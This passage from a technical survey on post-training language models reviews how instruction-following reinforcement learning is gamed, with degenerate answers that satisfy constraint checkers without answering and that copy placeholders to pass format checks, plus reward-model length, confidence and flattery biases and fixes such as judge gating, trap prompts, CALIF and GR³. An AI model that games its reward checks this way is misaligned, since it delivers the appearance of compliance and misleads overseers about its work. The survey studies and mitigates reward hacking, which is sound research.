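Ai2 also left out the KL penalty and reported that this did not cause overoptimisation. The lower ratings for quality cast doubt on that claim for constraint prompts, although tests on smaller models suggest that a KL penalty would not have solved the problem.

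### Adding a reward model's score

After seeing IF-RLVR produce strings of keywords, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the constraint checks. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, an answer earns

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if it meets no constraint.

In the previous section's example, the prompt asked for an explanation of inflation in under 50 words, without commas, using "prices" twice. Suppose each constraint is worth one point and the reward model scores only the two clear explanations above 7:

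| | Constraints met | New reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clear 31-word explanation | 1 | 2 | −0.45 |
| A clear 120-word explanation | 2 | 3 | +1.34 |
| "Inflation is when things inflate" | 2 | 1.5 | −1.34 |
| "Prices prices" | 3 | 2.5 | +0.45 |

"Prices prices" no longer ranks first, but training still makes it more likely and the clear short answer less likely. Being good rather than bad adds only 1.5 points to an answer's score, so a bad answer that meets two more constraints still scores higher than a good one.

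The experiment restored most of the lost chat quality but gave up most of the progress on new constraints:

| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Before | Constraint checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |

The model recovered 84% of its AlpacaEval loss but kept only about a quarter of its IFBench gain. The two runs may not be fully comparable, because the mixed-reward result comes after 1,100 steps with eight answers per prompt, whereas the team usually used 16 answers and trained for about 2,000 steps. Some of the missing IFBench gain could therefore be due to less training.

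The threshold is also crude. The team chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score, but preference training only teaches a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. On some prompts, every answer may score above 7. If they all also meet at least one constraint, each gets the same extra point, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group average. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt would avoid this.

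### Requiring the answer to fulfil the request

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, made answering the request a condition for any reward at all:

reward = T × V

Here V is 1 if the answer meets every constraint, and T is 1 if it passes IntentCheck, an AI judge's test of whether the answer serves the instruction's purpose. If either is 0, so is the reward. Code checks constraints such as length, while the judge also assesses looser ones such as style. For IntentCheck, the judge is prompted to look for missing parts, faulty logic and unsafe content, and to fail an answer with any fault.

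Under this rule, "Prices prices" gets a reward of 0 no matter how many constraints it meets. But the other three answers in the inflation example also get 0, because each breaks at least one constraint. GRPO gets no training signal when every answer has the same reward.

Training therefore needs prompts that the model can sometimes get right. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct try each prompt eight times and kept those it passed one to four times. They added constraints to prompts that were too easy and rewrote ones that were too hard. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, skipping this selection lowered the final IFEval score by 4.6 points.

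#### Trap prompts

The team also wrote "trip wires", prompts that tempt a model to cheat in a recognisable way. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as a placeholder. A model that copies the placeholder passes a simple format check without writing a title. Other trip wires detect dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers.

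hacking rate = trap prompts whose answer matches a known exploit / all trap prompts

The trap prompts never affect the reward, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid their patterns just to score better on them. They are therefore a more independent measure than the checks used in training.

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hacking rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When they trained with code checks alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent hacking. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with the full method, so choosing by IFEval score would have favoured the model that hacked more.

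The traps detect only the exploits that someone has listed, so the share of empty answers may be higher than the 7.60% hacking rate. For example, the traps miss "No. 0 1 2 3 4" because it contains no copied placeholder or section marker.

Evidence on answer quality is more mixed. The 7B model's average over 12 general benchmarks barely changed, from 66.95 before training to 67.18 after. Its score on WildBench, a test with realistic user tasks, rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but the judge was the same Qwen model that had supplied the reward. On FollowBench, which uses instructions with up to five constraints, the average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but the score for constraints on content fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

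### Comparing an answer with what the model would normally write

Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which uses the frozen starting model to estimate whether an answer looks like a normal reply to the request. It needs no reward model or judge during training.

The idea comes from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and an answer *y*,

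p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer. The best answer is therefore the one that maximises

log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, which is what a checker tests. The second measures how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. IF-RLVR's reward leaves out the second term.

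Suppose a model that sees only "Explain inflation" gives a clear explanation of under 50 words 2% of the time, an empty sentence 0.01% of the time, and a longer answer otherwise. Clear explanations then make up 99.5% of the answers under 50 words. Using Bayes' rule to condition on the word limit keeps that preference for clear answers, whereas a word counter gives both kinds of short answer the same score.

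CALIF measures the second term as an average per token:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Bayes' rule gives the total, not the average, but each extra token usually lowers the total, so rewarding it would favour very short answers. Averaging fixes this, but endless repetition can then score very well, because a phrase becomes more predictable each time the model repeats it. The derivation explains why likelihood under the request matters, but it doesn't prove that this reward is right.

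#### The three regions

Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. CALIF scores both answers as replies to the request alone. The score of the answer written with the constraints is the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the score of the answer written without them is the upper bound, ℓ₁. With V now the share of constraints that an answer meets, the reward is

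- V if ℓ < ℓ₀
- V + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and V > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁.

An answer that falls between the bounds but meets no constraint also gets a reward of 0. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, CALIF gives no bonus and still sets the reward to 0 above ℓ₁.

With invented bounds of −1.5 and −0.7, three answers to "Explain inflation in under 50 words" might score as follows:

| | Average log-likelihood | Region | Reward |
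|---|---|---|---|
| "Inflation is when things inflate" | −4.0 | Below both bounds | 1 |
| The clear 31-word explanation | −1.1 | Between the bounds | 1.1 |
| "Prices rise" written 24 times | −0.2 | Above both bounds | 0 |

All three replies keep to the word limit. The empty sentence gets the ordinary reward because it is an unlikely reply to the request. The clear explanation gets the bonus, and the repetition loses all its reward.

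The small bonus barely matters at first. If the fourth answer in the group is the 120-word explanation, which gets 0, GRPO gives the clear short answer an advantage of +1.09 and the empty sentence +0.90, so training makes both more likely. But once every answer passes the check, GRPO amplifies the bonus just as it amplified the tiny length differences described earlier. This may be why CALIF worked with every bonus the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

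#### What CALIF gained

Yoon and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning. The fifth setting used Tülu 3 8B DPO. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers. The averages over the five settings were:

| | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

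CALIF kept 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction without lowering average quality. In side-by-side comparisons across the five settings, its answers won 1,065 times, lost 222 times and tied 213 times.

In one example, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The IF-RLVR model listed the four terms after the right symbols but didn't define them. The CALIF model also used the symbols, and it defined each term in a line.

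Another prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function that didn't use any word more than five times. The original model already gave a proper explanation that met this constraint. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole answer was "config", which also met it.

CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, including AdvancedIF, while IF-RLVR did so in only 14. The comparisons overlap, since several score the same answers in different ways, but the difference is large. The result is encouraging because these benchmarks contain many requirements the training checkers did not cover.

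CALIF is not clearly better at teaching constraints than the earlier mix of checks and a reward model. On Tülu 3 8B DPO it scored 29.78 on IFBench, while the mixed reward scored 30 from the same starting model. The training and scoring differed, so only a direct comparison could rank the two methods. CALIF's clearest advantage is that it adds little computation, at most one extra pass of each answer through a reference model that KL-penalised training already keeps in memory.

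#### Why the reward needs both bounds

A simpler method would reward likelihood directly. Yoon and colleagues tried adding 0.1 × e^ℓ to the reward of any answer that met at least one constraint. On Qwen3-1.7B, this produced long, repetitive answers:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
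| Direct reward for likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The share of distinct two-token sequences in the answers fell from 71% to 18% under the direct reward. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which increased the bonus by only about 0.03 points, but that was enough for training to reinforce repetition.

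Removing the lower bound made CALIF behave much like IF-RLVR, because empty answers could also earn the bonus. Removing the upper bound made answers longer and worse, but did much less damage than the direct reward. The exact position of the bounds mattered less. Estimating them from eight answers of each kind instead of one, and making the region slightly narrower or wider, gave similar results.

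The bounds probably still deny some good answers a reward, since any answer that scores above ℓ₁ gets none. Suppose a prompt bans a word that the model would rarely use anyway. The model's answers with and without the ban then have nearly the same range of likelihoods, so at the start of training a new answer has about an even chance of scoring above ℓ₁, however good it is.

Hard constraints have the opposite problem. The starting model will often ignore a rule such as using only words of prime length, so the lower bound comes from ordinary prose. A good answer that follows the rule will read oddly and may fall below that bound, and then it gets no bonus over a bad one. This could partly explain why CALIF lost more than half of IF-RLVR's gain.

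#### Would a stronger KL penalty do the same?

Yoon and colleagues also tried to protect quality in IF-RLVR by raising the KL coefficient β in steps from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality of 3.98, but its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 28.78 at about the same quality.

The ordinary KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from how the starting model responds to the constrained prompt, even when those responses break the constraint. A strong penalty therefore also works against changes that would make the model follow the constraint. CALIF does not limit how far the policy can move in this way. With the KL penalty turned off, it still improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality.

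#### Would an AI judge do better?

The team also replaced the likelihood test with an AI judge. Any answer that met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average earned the same 0.1 bonus. One judge was the starting model, and the other was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Tülu 3 8B: satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: satisfaction | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
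|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| The model as its own judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF had the highest constraint satisfaction for both models, while the larger judge gave the best quality. The judges had an advantage on quality because their rating instructions in training were the same ones GPT-5.6 Sol used in the final test. Including the three other benchmarks, CALIF was best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen.

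This comparison doesn't show whether CALIF is better than IntentCheck, because the judges here could only add a small bonus, whereas IntentCheck can take away the whole reward.

### When a constraint should cost quality

Some constraints, such as a ban on repeating any word in a tiramisu recipe, make a good answer harder or impossible to write. If a user really wants such a constraint, following it means accepting a worse answer, and a reward that penalizes the drop in quality will teach the model to ignore the user.

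Some of the quality loss from IF-RLVR was avoidable, though. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. IF-RLVR lowered quality on these by 1.26 points on average, while CALIF left it almost unchanged (+0.01). The starting model had already written better answers that satisfied the constraints, so the constraints did not require the loss.

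On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and 0.28 with CALIF. That difference is harder to interpret because IF-RLVR passed more prompts, and the additional ones may have had constraints that leave less room for a good answer.

Constraints can also reduce accuracy, which is easier to judge than overall quality. *SciMIF* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B on scientific questions and found that both were generally more accurate in most fields without the added constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found a similar loss on maths problems. Lengthening the prompt hardly affected performance, so length alone didn't explain the loss. Telling the model to think first didn't remove it. Requiring a keyword doesn't change the solution to a maths problem, so at least some of this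 loss should be avoidable.

A more serious objection is that the quality score may penalize short answers even when the user asked for brevity. AI judges assign the score in all of Yoon and colleagues' experiments. Their rating instructions ask about depth, "sufficient detail" and creativity, and the rating is meant to reflect how well the answer fulfils the request. A good 31-word explanation of inflation could therefore lose points for its length. IF-RLVR cut Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 485 tokens to 152, so this may explain part of the measured drop in quality.

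The longest answers, averaging 1,677 tokens, received the lowest ratings, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. But a judge that penalizes repetition can still undervalue a good short answer. Ratings from people who can see the full prompt, comparing only answers that meet the constraint, would give a better estimate of how much quality IF-RLVR loses and CALIF preserves.

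## Removing length and style bias from the reward

Developers can also correct a learned reward directly by estimating how much it overrates long answers and subtracting that amount. The bias comes from the labels and from how reward models learn from them, but most corrections leave both unchanged and adjust only the score or the training objective.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

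corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model gives a bonus of *b* per token, the average length after full optimisation becomes m + (b − α)·s²/β. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.001 lengthened answers from 300 tokens to 500. A penalty of 0.001 brings them back to 300, but a penalty of 0.002 cuts them to 100, which is as far from 300 as the original bias had pushed them.

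The right value of α also changes during training. As *ODIN* (2024) points out, the relationship between reward and length shifts as the policy starts to write different answers.

Even a perfectly sized penalty doesn't teach a model to follow length instructions. Suppose one prompt asks for a short answer and another asks for a long one. On both, the starting model obeys half the time, obeying earns 0.2 points, and the long answer has 300 more tokens than the short one. With the same bonus of 0.001 per token and β at 0.05, full optimisation gives these results:

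| Share of answers that obey | Prompt asks for a short answer | Prompt asks for a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12% | over 99.9% |
| Penalty of 0.001 per token | 98% | 98% |
| Penalty of 0.002 per token | over 99.9% | 12% |

The largest penalty makes the model write short answers for everyone, including people who ask for long ones, so a team that tested only requests for brevity would wrongly conclude that it worked best. The middle row looks good only because the reward model in this example already rewards following instructions, which many real reward models hardly do.

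*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that found this kind of damage in practice. Two common corrections made rewards depend less on length but more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Some developers instead train on comparisons that state a length limit, which the next section covers.

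### A separate score for length

The team behind *ODIN*, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. During training, their sum has to predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_Q(A) + r_L(A) − r_Q(B) − r_L(B))

A second loss pushes the two scores apart:

length loss = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

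This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. If labellers chose a 120-word answer over a 31-word one mostly because it looked thorough, the length head can account for that choice, so the quality head doesn't have to. The team then discarded the length head and trained the policy on r_Q alone.

The team plotted each policy's score against its average response length to compare methods fairly. At the same length, policies trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model. A plain length penalty also helped, but less.

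Later attempts to reproduce the benefit have been less successful. In one described by Lamparth and colleagues, a judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 31%, but the test didn't match the policies by length. In another, the ODIN policy's length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. The ODIN policy also did worse than the model before training, so that run may simply have failed.

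ODIN also aims for zero correlation between quality and length, which may be the wrong target. Bu and colleagues kept the length head and learned how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred their policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 28%, even though their policy's answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). This is only one training run, but the approach is better suited to length instructions because the value of extra length depends on the prompt.

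### Two corrections for training directly on comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model from which to subtract a penalty. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) therefore puts the penalty into the training objective. If the policy is the exact optimum for the reward r − α|y|, then

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α · |y| + a constant for each prompt

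Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant. With *w* for the chosen answer and *l* for the rejected one, the loss becomes

−log σ(β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) + α · (|w| − |l|))

The last term treats length as part of the reason for the label. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two answers have 120 and 31 tokens. At the start of training, both log ratios are zero, so the formula gives the longer answer a 71% chance of winning. A label favoring the shorter answer is therefore less expected, and training gives it about 2.4 times as much weight as a label favoring the longer one. Ordinary DPO would weight both labels equally.

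The paper reports better performance once length is taken into account, but its results on Reddit summaries are mixed. At one setting of β, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. The paper calls this drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. They also point out that in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward when measured on the trained policy's own answers. With ordinary DPO, the reward's dependence on length was weak on the original preference data and much stronger on the policy's answers, so checking only the training data would have missed most of it.

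*SimPO* (2024) changes how the policy's probabilities become a reward. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so it usually gets lower as the answer gets longer. If every token has a log probability of −1, a 120-token answer totals −120 and a 31-token answer totals −31. A method that used these sums as rewards would have to raise the longer answer's total by 89 to match the shorter one's, which would inflate the probability of long text generally. DPO partly avoids this by comparing each answer with the reference policy, but its log ratios are still sums over tokens.

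SimPO uses the average per token, so the two answers above start level at −1. It also needs no reference policy, and it asks the chosen answer to win by a margin γ. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts the method to mathematical reasoning, gives the loss as

−log σ((β/|w|) · log π(w) − (β/|l|) · log π(l) − γ)

In the CALIF experiments, a direct reward for average likelihood led to endless repetition. SimPO is less prone to this because it trains on a fixed set of answers instead of rewarding the policy's own outputs. But it has no reference policy, so no term in the loss limits how far the policy moves. Lamparth and colleagues note that the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the length correction on quality, so SimPO's good scores are weak evidence about that part of the method.

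Like a fixed penalty, neither loss takes account of the length a user asked for.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues looked for the pattern in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to length, then removed it. This method, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, works on a trained reward model without retraining it.

For the grade-school maths problems described earlier, they compared the activations for verbose and concise correct answers to the same question. The length direction **p** is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

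**p** = normalise(average activations for verbose answers − average activations for concise answers)

For each new answer with activations **h**, they subtract the part that lies along this direction:

**h**_new = **h** − α · (**p** · **h**) · **p**

When α is 1, the correction removes that part completely. If the last layer computes the reward as **w** · **h**, the correction lowers the reward by α · (**p** · **h**) · (**w** · **p**). The reduction depends on how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose (**p** · **h**) and how much it rewards verbosity (**w** · **p**). If the model penalises verbosity, the correction raises the reward for verbose answers.

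The correction reduced bias both for and against long answers. For the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had scored long correct answers too low, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. For four of the five reward models, the corrected version had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of between 51.5% and 54.4% against the original. For the fifth, from the Allen Institute, the win rate was 46.2%. Average accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of the gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy with the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

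Some other biases also have a simple direction. Removing the direction for hedging phrases made reward models penalize tentative answers less. But the full correction isn't always best. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between reward models' preferences for stated confidence and whether an answer was right. Removing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one Skywork model and lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. Applying the correction at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged.

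Flattery was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the four newer reward models favoured it between 24% and 58% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. They also found that rewards depended weakly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, a style bias they class as too complex for this method. Removing a direction therefore seems suited to length and hedging, but there is no reason to expect it to work for every kind of style.

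### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

A length penalty creates a second way to earn reward, because a policy can gain points by writing less even if the answer gets worse. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

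Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in the group of answers to the same prompt. A worthless answer gets no reward, however short it is.

The table uses invented quality scores to compare the two approaches on four answers to "Explain inflation". The penalty is 0.01 points per word, and α in GR³ is 0.33, the value Li and colleagues used.

| | Words | Quality | With a subtracted penalty | With GR³ |
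|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inflation is when things inflate" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A clear short explanation | 31 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| A clear longer explanation | 120 | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
| The longer explanation with padding | 240 | 0.9 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty ranks the empty answer above a good explanation, while GR³ ranks it last. A weaker penalty would also rank the empty answer last in this example, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a penalty reduced the task reward at every strength they tried.

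Multiplying a reward by a length penalty works only if the reward is positive. Halving a reward of −2 gives −1, so being long would raise a bad answer's reward. Raw reward-model scores can be negative, so Li and colleagues first compared each answer's score with that of a reference answer and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

They wanted an answer with the group's top reward and average length to still score at least as high as the group's average after rescaling, so they chose the largest α that met this condition almost every time in a short trial run.

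The results on chat are impressive. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model, using prompts from the Arena:

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | Average tokens | AlpacaEval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| With plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| With GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
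| With plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| With GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, while GR³ scored slightly higher with almost no change in length. The answers evidently didn't need to be longer to score well with the judge. In separate runs on maths problems, GR³ shortened a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning while improving its accuracy, so it wasn't just cutting necessary work.

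GR³ still favours shorter answers on every prompt. If a user asks for at least 500 words and the group averages 500, a 400-word answer gets a factor about 5% larger than a 500-word one. A decent reward for following the instruction could outweigh that advantage, but GR³ doesn't provide one. It also doesn't penalise a 60-word answer for breaking a 50-word limit. The answer only gets a smaller factor than shorter answers in the group.

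### When one bias replaces another

Long answers tend to contain more caveats, examples and formatting than short ones, so a correction aimed at length may change those too. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where developers correct one bias in a reward and training then exploits a correlated one.

They sort the results of a correction by whether the true quality of the policy's answers changed and whether any unwanted trait other than the target changed.

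| True quality | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can easily seem fully successful when overall quality improves, even if a new bias develops. Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to design it. A length correction fitted to AI judges' preferences might succeed where one fitted to human preferences fails.

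#### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, as in RewardBench 2. They can check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But during training the policy generates new answers, and how these change depends on which traits occur together in the policy's own output.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model. Each answer has three traits, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them up, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. If the traits are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, removing the length bonus changes the average of any trait by

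−(covariance of that trait with length) / β

This is the earlier formula for length growth, extended to traits that vary along with length. With β at 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
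| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test answers are identical in all four rows, so any test on those answers gives identical results. Adding more test questions, measuring more traits in the same answers, or even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

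The proof shows that a fixed test can't guarantee success, not that such tests are useless. Lamparth and colleagues themselves cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy correlated fairly well with the results of optimisation, at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. There is also an exception when the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known, because developers can then reweight the answers to estimate what the optimised policy will write. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

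A second experiment shows the gap with real reward models. The correction fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length, then subtracts the curve. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 with answers to different prompts pooled together. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

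The two figures can differ because some prompts get long answers with low scores and others get short answers with high scores, which can cancel out a within-prompt preference for length when all answers are pooled. Best-of-n and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so they still exploit that preference. On maths problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by the Allen Institute's reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%. The team used the same standard strength for every reward model, and tuning it might have given better results. Removing a direction did better in the same tests, but Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

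### What a length penalty did to accuracy

To look for substitution in an actual training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and trained each version with four random seeds. They then had the models answer TriviaQA questions and state their confidence in each answer.

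| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens on chat prompts | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (calibration error) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by about a sixth, but the model also became more confident while getting far more trivia questions wrong. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU showed no loss of knowledge, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems.

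Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as harmful substitution. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already give higher scores to confident-sounding answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't directly show that rewards for confidence caused the change in the policy. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may have damaged the model's free-form answers in some other way that left it overconfident. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%, and the team tested only one policy and one reward model.

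The penalty didn't clearly affect sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. But in a separate analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore still encourage sycophancy by favouring these endorsements.

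Other length penalties have had milder side effects. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on maths problems with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Its accuracy on competition maths held up. On 100 real chat prompts, an AI judge found confident falsehoods, confusion, and too much or too little detail about as often as in a version trained without the penalty. But the model took more shortcuts. When asked to count spelling mistakes in a long text, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once instead of going word by word, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. It also refused requests for help with fraud more curtly.

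Differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. In the maths experiment, a wrong answer earned nothing however short it was, as in GR³, and no learned reward favoured a confident tone. In the Llama experiment, a short answer gained points even if it was wrong. Testing both kinds of penalty with the same reward model would show which difference matters.

### Testing the answers the new model writes

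Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five, including length-regularised DPO, lowered quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the team's own re-tests. Another twelve, including ODIN, improved the policy's answers, but their developers didn't measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO, lacked a clear measurement of how the correction alone affected the policy's quality.

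Some of the twelve corrections may well be clean successes, and a developer may reasonably accept a small rise in one bias in return for much better answers. But none of the 30 papers measured the policy's confidence, which is one of the traits a length correction is most likely to change. GR³, which isn't in the survey, didn't measure confidence in its chat experiments either. Testing confidence and factual accuracy there would be especially informative because GR³ used the same Skywork reward model as the Llama experiment.

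The main advice is to test the corrected reward by optimising a policy against it, at least with best-of-n or a short training run, and comparing the answers with those from a policy optimised against the original reward. Besides quality, developers should track length, confidence and sycophancy, and ideally formatting and hedging. The judge of quality should differ from the reward model, or it may share the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

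Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models, since the same correction can help one and harm another. They also suggest reporting the spread of rewards before and after the correction. Halving every reward makes the policy behave as if the KL penalty had doubled, but a ranking test can't detect this because the rankings don't change.

If quality falls, trying weaker versions of the correction helps find the cause. If some weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as the extra detail that made some long answers better.

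These tests can rule out substitution only among the traits that developers measure. For a model that has to follow length instructions, developers should include prompts that ask for short answers and prompts that ask for long ones, count the words in each answer, and rate its quality separately. If a correction merely makes answers shorter, the results would show better compliance on the short-answer prompts and worse compliance on the long-answer prompts.

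## Rewards built from checklists and rubrics

A length penalty favors shorter answers, whatever the user asked for. Developers can avoid this by deriving the scoring criteria from the instruction, so that a short answer scores higher only when the user wanted one. The simplest version adds a word limit to ordinary preference data. More general versions score each answer against a checklist or *rubric*, a list of separate criteria written for one prompt.

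### Preference pairs with a stated word limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* starts from ordinary comparisons and adds a sentence to the prompt that sets a maximum number of words. The researchers skipped pairs whose answers differed by fewer than ten words. They made two new training examples from each of the others:

- In one, the limit is ten words above the length of the longer answer. Both answers meet it, so the original label stands.
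- In the other, the limit falls at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer meets it, so the shorter answer wins, whichever one people had preferred.

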